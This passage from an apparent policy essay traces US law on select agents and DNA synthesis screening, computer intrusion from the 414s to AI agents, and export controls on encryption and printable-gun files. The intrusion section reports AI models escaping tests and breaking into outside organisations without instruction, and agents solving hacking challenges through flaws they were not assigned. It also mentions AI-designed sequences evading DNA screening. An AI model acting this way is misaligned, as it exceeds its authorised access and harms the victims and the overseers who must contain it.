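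The second step, the Bioterrorism Act, covered everybody else. The U.S. House of Representatives had earlier passed a bill that would punish unregistered possession with up to five years in prison. The president signed the Act on 12 June 2002. It replaced the transfer provisions of section 511 with a broader scheme that covered possession and use as well as transfer, and it gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over diseases of crops and livestock. Interim rules took effect in February 2003.

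The general duty to register possession began about sixteen months after the anthrax letters, but almost eight years after Harris's order. Harris's order had already led to a list, a registration office and a text to amend, and the anthrax letters created the political will to extend them.

The completed law did not closely fit the crime that prompted it. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job gave him lawful access to anthrax. He died in 2008 without being tried, and outside scientists have questioned part of the evidence. If the FBI was right, registration would not have made his possession illegal. It is unclear whether the background checks in the 2002 Act would have caught him.

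### How a list goes out of date

The select agent rules cover a list of named organisms and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, submit its staff to a federal security check, meet safety and security standards, and accept inspections. It may transfer the agent only to another registered holder. The main advantage of a list is that a scientist can look up a name and know whether the rules apply.

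The list and every law that refers to it must be kept current. The criminal ban on possession identified its agents by citing numbered sections of the health department's regulations. When the department reorganised those regulations in March 2005, the statute kept the old numbers, and some toxins dropped out of the ban. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for this reason. A 2019 U.S. House report presented a bill to clarify which agents the offence covered, and Congress passed the bill that year, fourteen years after the regulations changed.

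A more serious weakness is that a list of organisms mainly controls samples. Companies can now make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer submits online. JCVI, an American genomics institute, warned that this could let a terrorist build a virus from its published sequence without obtaining a sample. The select agent rules cover some genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but they do not require companies to screen their orders.

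### Demonstrations without an attack

Researchers announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and others reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts that a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome in 2006. In 2017 a Canadian team disclosed that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail. Each episode alarmed specialists, but none had a victim, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event more or less requires one.

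The usual proposal is screening, in which a company compares each order with databases of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended government guidelines for screening. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses. The following October, four years after the board's recommendation, HHS issued its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010).

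Some experts preferred industry standards to regulation. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that such standards, with government encouragement, would adapt to new technology more easily. Later experience gives this argument some support. In October 2025 researchers reported that AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. An agency whose rules specified a particular screening program would have struggled to update them as quickly.

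But voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a well-paid employee has to investigate every near match. She proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, which would turn the expense into a commercial advantage.

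The White House adopted that idea five years later in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), which required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement was to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, on 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a series of "reactive steps" by government and private bodies.

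### Who has to screen

The 2026 policy is much stronger than the 2010 guidance, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. NTI is an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a sequence) and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas the 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

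These penalties depend on federal money. A private company or individual that takes none has no duty to buy from a certified supplier, and a supplier that sells only to such customers has no duty to screen. Because the policy is an executive one, the next president can also revise it, as was true of Biden's framework. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) reports, citing the journal *Science*, that several experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the exemption for short sequences leaves a way around the screening. Gronvall points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to take back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

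| Date | Transfer of listed agents | Possession of listed agents | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | May 1995 at the latest | May 1995 at the latest | 2002, poliovirus |
| Triggering incident | Harris's order, May 1995 | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | None |
| Enactment | 24 April 1996 | 26 October 2001; 12 June 2002 | No statute; White House policy of 5 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 24 April 1996 | On enactment, with registration rules in February 2003 | In stages until October 2027 |
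| First enforceable duty | 15 April 1997 | October 2001 for barred people; February 2003 for other holders | For federal grantees only, in stages until October 2027 |

Europe does not seem to be ahead of the United States. British screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt them before they take effect. There is no clear sign that either the EU or the UK had a binding duty in force by late 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers. A rule limited to federal grantees gives them less reason to do so than a market-wide rule would.

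### What AI adds to the case for a statute

AI could give untrained people the knowledge they now lack to make biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, treated the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a warning. Its developer, Anthropic, could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make and use such weapons. Anthropic added safeguards, but Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, expected other developers to match the model within months, perhaps with open-weight models. He accepted that Anthropic might be wrong about the danger and that the main obstacle might be laboratory materials rather than knowledge.

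Written tests partly support the worry. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI help scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices scored about half as high, which suggests they did not get the full benefit of the AI's help, though the models they used may have been weaker.

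Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, in the first randomised trial of its kind. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in mid-2025 with 153 people who had minimal experience of biology. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group, so AI gave no significant advantage.

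So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The models have also improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 answered more accurately. The 2025 result was therefore partly due to errors that developers have since reduced, so it is weak evidence about current models. Still, accurate advice does not give a novice manual skill, and only another trial could show how much it helps.

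Screening is attractive partly because it does not require settling this dispute. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge and the ability to use it. A company can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model the customer consulted, even an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The article estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so a customer refused under an American statute could try elsewhere.

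The DNA manufacturers that would pay for mandatory screening largely support it. In June 2026 leaders of American manufacturers signed an open letter calling for a mandate, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter. Gronvall's account would explain the manufacturers' support, since a universal rule would impose the same expense on competitors who now avoid it. The AI companies' motives are more mixed, because they have reason to fear the misuse of their models but would also pay almost nothing for a duty on DNA suppliers.

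The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write screening regulations. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law covering every supplier, with binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Industry opposition cannot explain much of this delay, because companies are willing to be regulated. The danger is also known and the bills are written, but Congress has no attack to respond to.

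## Computer intrusion law from 1983 to AI agents

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in October 1984, after intruders had broken into computers, although the best-known of them had caused only about $1,500 of damage. It broadened the law in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so prosecutors already had a charge to use when a student's program crashed computers across the internet two years later. In 2026 lawyers disagreed about whether the act applies when an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter.

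### Break-ins before the statute

The harm that computer misuse could do became apparent in the early 1970s, according to *Cybercrime's Scope* (Kerr, 2003), a law professor's history and critique of computer misuse statutes. No legislature had yet written a computer crime law, so prosecutors turned to property crimes. Trespass and burglary seemed the natural charges, but both required a person to enter land or a building, and a hacker could stay at home. Kerr found no computer misuse prosecution that had used either, and there was no general federal trespass law.

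Theft law was more flexible, although theft normally means depriving an owner of property, and a hacker who copies a file leaves the original in place. In the 1970s, a man named Seidlitz used a stolen password to download valuable software from his former employer. The company still had its copy, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over interstate wires. Virginia's highest court, however, held in 1977 that using a computer without permission was not larceny.

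Kerr thinks the courts were really asking whether anyone had suffered harm. One court found that a drug enforcement agent had converted government property by downloading the names of undercover agents, which he planned to sell to dealers. A later court found no such crime when an intelligence employee stored hundreds of documents about ballroom dancing on a classified computer. The results were sensible but hard to predict, and a hacker who looked around and left might have committed no crime. Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, compared this approach to abolishing burglary and charging an intruder in a shop with stealing floor space.

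Florida passed the first state computer crime law in 1978. Vermont, the last state, followed in 1999.

### The 414s and *WarGames*

The 414s were a group of young people from Milwaukee, aged 16 to 22, who named themselves after the local telephone area code. In 1982 and 1983 they dialled into dozens of computer systems, including those of a bank, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York. They often got in with default passwords printed in the manufacturer's manuals. At Sloan-Kettering they accidentally deleted billing records, causing $1,500 of damage. Most of them avoided prosecution by agreeing to stop and to pay for the damage. The adults whom prosecutors charged pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls.

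*WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened in June 1983. On 8 June, President Reagan asked officials whether such a thing could really happen, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*. A week later General Vessey, the country's senior military officer, told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan (2016) traces a series of studies from that exchange to a directive that Reagan signed fifteen months later. The directive was a classified policy on the security of telecommunications and information systems. It created no crime, although in a popular story the film frightened Reagan into supporting a hacking law.

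The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a subcommittee hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, nine months before *WarGames* opened. The 414s had also begun their break-ins before the film came out. The film influenced the statute by making the danger easy to picture. Newspapers called the Los Alamos break-in "the 'WarGames' case", and the House committee's report on the 1984 bill cited the film as a realistic portrayal of what a home computer could do.

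In September 1983 Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, testified before a House subcommittee. BRG's *Nervous System* describes him appearing alongside the Los Alamos security chief whose defences he had beaten. House members introduced six computer crime bills that year with little idea of the size of the problem. In an October memo, Roberts (1983), a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, noted that the FBI had no accurate statistics on computer crime.

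The 1984 law, which Congress passed as part of a large spending measure, protected only classified information, certain financial records and government computers, so it did not cover the deletion of a private hospital's billing records. The 1986 Act made it an offence to cause at least $1,000 of loss by damaging a "federal interest computer", a term that included computers used in a crime across state lines. A call from Milwaukee that caused $1,500 of damage in New York would have met this test.

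| Date | 1984 law | 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | Early 1970s | Early 1970s |
| Triggering incident | The 414s' break-ins, public by August 1983 | None |
| Enactment | 12 October 1984 | 16 October 1986 |
| Entry into force | The same day | The same day |
| First enforceable duty | The same day | The same day |

The law came about fourteen months after the publicity over the 414s and more than ten years after the first signs of the danger. As with the drug law of 1938, a bill already existed when the incident made it urgent.

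### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. On 2 November 1988, he released a worm he had written, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision in his appeal, describes how carefully he planned its spread. The worm got in through flaws in two common programs, through trusted connections between machines and by guessing passwords.

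Morris did not want the worm to crash anything. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. He expected programmers to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. The cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

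The 1986 Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" a federal interest computer without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the 1984 law had stated a mental requirement for both the access and the damage, while the new offence stated it only for the access. Morris had deliberately sent his program into computers where he had no account, so he was guilty even though the damage was accidental. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

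Prosecutors could try Morris under existing law even though Congress had not foreseen his worm, because the statute defined the offence by an act and its result without specifying the technique.

Congress amended the act in 1990, 1994, 1996, 2001 and 2008, among other years. The 2001 amendments have the clearest link to an incident. They were part of the PATRIOT Act, which followed the September 11 attacks, but those attacks were not computer intrusions. The 1994 amendments dealt with the transmission of damaging code, which suggests the worm's influence, and let victims sue. No comparable incident prompted the 1996 extension to ordinary computers.

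### Access, authorisation and intent

The act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, contains several offences. Four of them matter most for an intrusion by software:

| Offence | Mental state for the entry or transmission | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access | None stated |
| Sending damaging code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access | Recklessness, meaning disregard of a known risk |
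| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | None stated |

Access must also be "without authorization" or, for some offences, must "exceed" authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the act. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

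The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Kerr had argued in 2003 for requiring a technical barrier, since otherwise millions of people might commit crimes by ignoring a website's terms of service.

*Van Buren* does little to protect the developer of an agent that steals a password or exploits a flaw, because such an agent has bypassed a restriction on access. It is harder to determine who gained the access and what that person intended.

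### An agent that leaves its test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three other organisations. Both developers had set their models a task but had not told them to enter the victims' systems.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered who "accesses" a computer when a person uses an AI agent. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had won an order blocking the assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "whoever" in the act means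 a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the ruling gives AI developers some protection. That protection probably does not cover a developer's own tests, where the developer is also the user. The developer chooses the task and runs the agent, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would tend to make the developer the one who accessed the victim's computer. The analogy to the case is imperfect because Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to visit Amazon.

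Intent is the harder element to prove. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, but the law then attributes the employee's intent to the company, and a tool has no intent to attribute. Treating the agent as a tool helps a prosecutor show that the developer gained access, but the prosecutor must still find a human who intended to gain it.

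Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's computer crime unit on cybersecurity, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo reaches a similar conclusion about intent. Yet a May 2026 paper had already warned that agents on the same hacking test looked for ways in that nobody had assigned them. One model in that paper completed 210 challenges but got credit for only 120, because it solved the other 90 through a flaw other than the assigned one.

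Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks such warnings change the answer. He told Johnson that a developer could plead ignorance after the first intrusion, but not after the third or fourth. This is a good argument that later intrusions are reckless, but a weaker one that they are intentional, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular agent will enter a particular company's computers. In 1986, Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" for some offences to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, according to the Senate report.

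### Recklessness and negligence

The most developed argument for liability relies on the reckless damage offence. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, argues that a developer may recklessly disregard a known risk if it tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, disables the model's safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. The note cites *Morris* and a 2021 case against Porsche, in which a court accepted that owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a vehicle.

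In both precedents, however, the defendant meant to reach the computers. Porsche sent its update to the cars, and Morris designed his worm to enter other people's machines. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked how the OpenAI case differs from the Morris worm, since both were experiments that escaped. Morris built his program to spread, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its models. Under (a)(5)(B), the access must still be intentional, and recklessness applies only to the damage.

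A prosecutor could reply that Morris did not choose each computer either, and that someone who deploys a hacking agent intends hacking in general. This argument might persuade a court if the developer gave the agent free access to the internet, but it is less convincing if the developer authorised attacks only on its own test machines. Staff who watched an agent enter a stranger's system and let it continue would face much greater legal risk, because they would then know about the intrusion.

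No version of the offence makes negligent entry a crime. Even (a)(5)(C), which states no mental requirement for the damage, requires intentional access. Civil claims under the act require a violation, and the act separately bars such claims for negligent software design. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that most suits will take this route and notes that repeated incidents would make it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Such a suit could compensate a victim, but it would not give an authority a rule to enforce before the next test.

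Courts had not resolved the criminal issue by October 2026. An executive order in June had directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order cannot remove an element of a crime. In September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that he would pursue people who create models to commit crimes. That description would exclude an accident in a test. Sokhansanj suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that Congress may need to act.

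### Tools that can break in

The act punishes intrusion and certain related conduct, such as sending damaging code. It does not punish making or holding a program merely because the program can break into computers. It does ban trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud. A programmer who builds a tool for a particular criminal may also be guilty as an accomplice. A ban on mere possession would also cover security testers, who make and share such tools for their work.

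Legislatures can write such offences. US identity fraud law covers possessing some false authentication materials, as Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* explains. In 2006 Britain made it an offence to supply a hacking tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in British law for someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause harm.

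An American developer can therefore train a model that is very good at hacking, and keep or publish its weights, without committing an intrusion offence. If someone downloads the model and uses it to break into a bank's computers and steal from its customers, that person violates the act. The developer has not accessed the bank's computers and, without a link to the crime, is not an accomplice.

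## Encryption software and printable guns: law applied to files

Intrusion law does not restrict the publication of model weights, but American officials have twice tried to stop people from publishing other files they considered dangerous. They used export controls against encryption software in the 1990s and against designs for 3D-printed guns from 2013. Both times a rule already existed when the file appeared, but copies spread before officials could enforce it. The government dropped most of its controls on published encryption code in 2000 but still controls some gun files.

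### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were once its main users, and the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List of military goods that need an export licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper on restricting AI models, quotes the entry as covering software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

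In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. He hurried its release because a Senate bill could have required communications companies to give the government access to their customers' messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and copies soon left the country. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and even a conviction would not have recovered the copies.

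Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. It refused permission for both his academic paper and his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He sued. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), a district court held that the paper and the code were both speech, and that the licence requirement was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government bar on expression before publication.

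In November 1996, while that case continued, President Clinton transferred most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, but exporters still needed licences. His order justified the controls by what encryption software does, rather than by any information it conveys. The new rules exempted code printed in a book but controlled the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP's code and rebuilt the program from them.

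A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The panel also objected that the licensing procedure gave officials too much discretion and applicants no meaningful review by a court. But the Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before a new ruling. The opinion therefore binds no court, although it is the most famous precedent for the slogan "code is speech."

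Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

By then Commerce had changed its rules. From January 2000 anyone could post encryption source code publicly without a licence after emailing the government a copy or the web address. Companies could export most retail products after a single review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, credits his case with the change. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, so it is hard to tell how much the case contributed.

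The controls lasted almost nine years after PGP's spread showed that they could not contain a free program. The controls had more effect on companies, which shipped weakened versions of their web browsers abroad to protect their foreign sales.

### The published exclusion

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control the export of civilian goods, software and technical information that also have military uses. Under the published exclusion in section 734.7, the regulations do not cover unclassified software or technology once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Someone can do this through a library, an open conference or a public website.

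The exclusion depends on who can get the file, not on how dangerous it is. A company needs a licence to email a controlled design to one foreign customer, but generally not to post it on a public website. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The exclusion also has a practical basis, since a licence cannot keep a file from foreigners who can already download it.

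Commerce has made two exceptions. The first keeps published encryption software controlled unless its source code is public and the publisher has met any applicable notice requirement. The second, section 734.7(c), covers gun files and arose from a dispute that began in 2013.

### Plastic guns and the Liberator

Congress had banned undetectable guns 25 years earlier. In the 1980s the Austrian company Glock began selling a pistol with a plastic frame. It still contained plenty of metal, but politicians feared that hijackers would carry it through airports undetected. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 prohibits making, selling or possessing a gun that is harder for a metal detector to find than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. Congress included a sunset clause and renewed the Act in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024.

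In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. The design included a block of steel to comply with the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988, but a user could leave it out. Making the gun without the steel was already a crime, but the Act did not cover the files. Congress renewed the Act that December without extending it to the files or adopting a proposal to require metal parts that an owner could not remove.

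Within days, the State Department told Wilson to take the files down because posting them where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. He complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other websites carried copies.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the controls during the case. The government was winning but settled in 2018, agreeing to let Wilson publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards his legal costs. A group of states sued to stop the release, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July, the day before Wilson planned to repost the files. The judge ruled in 2019 that the State Department had acted unlawfully because it had neither given Congress the required notice nor adequately explained its change of position.

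In January 2020 the government transferred most civilian firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The published exclusion would then have freed the gun files, so Commerce added section 734.7(c). It keeps a file under control, even when the file is on the open internet, if two conditions hold:

- The file is for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself.
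- It is in an electronic format ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to use.

The states obtained another injunction, which kept the files under State Department control until the Ninth Circuit lifted it in 2021. The rule is narrow. It does not cover printed drawings, and people could dispute whether it covers a design that needs conversion before a printer can use it. It also governs exports, so it does not stop an American from giving the file to another American in the United States.

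| Date | Undetectable Firearms Act | Section 734.7(c) | New Jersey's file law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | May 2013, the Liberator | May 2013 | May 2013 |
| Triggering incident | None | None; the 2018 settlement raised the issue | None; the 2018 settlement raised the issue |
| Enactment | November 1988 | January 2020 | November 2018 |
| Entry into force | December 1988 | March 2020 | November 2018 |
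| First enforceable duty | December 1988 | 2021, when the injunction ended | November 2018 |

### New Jersey's law and the courts in 2026

States can regulate what export law does not cover. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action if it kept publishing gun files for the state's residents (Courthouse News Service, *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). The legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026).

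The Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not put forward enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. Colion Noir's *Third Circuit*, a gun-rights commentary, quotes a passage of the opinion that excludes "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" from protection. The ruling is narrower than the general approval of laws regulating distribution described in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by Everytown Law, which is part of a group that supports gun control.

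The court refused a rehearing in April. Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In September, the justices ordered New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). They had not yet agreed to hear the case.

Other laws regulate the guns rather than the files. Sixteen states restrict homemade firearms, according to Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026). In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on gun kits and unfinished parts, holding that the ATF had the power to make it. The Court left constitutional objections for later cases. In August 2026 a Texas judge struck the rule down on constitutional grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. In September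 a Delaware judge ruled against the state's ban on unfinished frames, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. Both rulings rely at least partly on the right to bear arms, which would not help an AI developer. The New Jersey case matters more for AI because it concerns a file and the right to free speech.

### Whether model weights are speech

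The test for a law against publishing weights would depend on whether a court treated the weights as speech and on what the law targeted. If weights are not speech, the government would usually need only a rational reason for the law. If they are partly expressive but the law targets what they do, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not restrict much more expression than it needs to. If the law targets the content of speech, strict scrutiny applies, and most laws fail it. The law must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

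Rozenshtein thinks weights are functional rather than expressive. Engineers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. A model with a trillion weights, printed at 2,000 numbers a page, would fill 500 million pages, so nobody could print and scan it as volunteers did with PGP's source code. Rozenshtein also borrows Orin Kerr's argument that selling padlocks is not a form of speech, even though a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works.

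Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield extended the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that a training process, rather than a person, produces the weights. A safety law would restrict the weights because they enable dangerous acts, and courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on readable source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech. The three professors still expect that courts would strike down a law forbidding models to criticise the government.

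The main reply is *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), which argues that a language model's weights are data rather than instructions, and that they represent a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court protects such editorial choices, including those made in compiling other people's words. People can't read weights, but they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the music on the disc is still speech.

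The comparison with a disc is weaker than it looks, because a disc plays the recording the musician chose, while a model produces sentences that none of its makers chose or foresaw. Paradis has a better point about editorial selection, since a model trained only on one television channel's transcripts would produce text with a recognisable outlook. A law aimed at that outlook should face strict scrutiny, but the editorial argument does less to protect a model from a law aimed at its ability to break into computers.

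The Third Circuit's ruling partly supports both sides. Weights look much like functional code, but a developer could offer better evidence of expressive use than Defense Distributed did. Researchers publish weights alongside papers, and others study them to test the papers' claims. The EFF argues that restricting access to models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption software. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends a separate claim, that what a model writes is protected. A court could accept that claim and still allow limits on distributing the weights, because people can read a model's answers through hosted access.

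### What a licensing scheme would need

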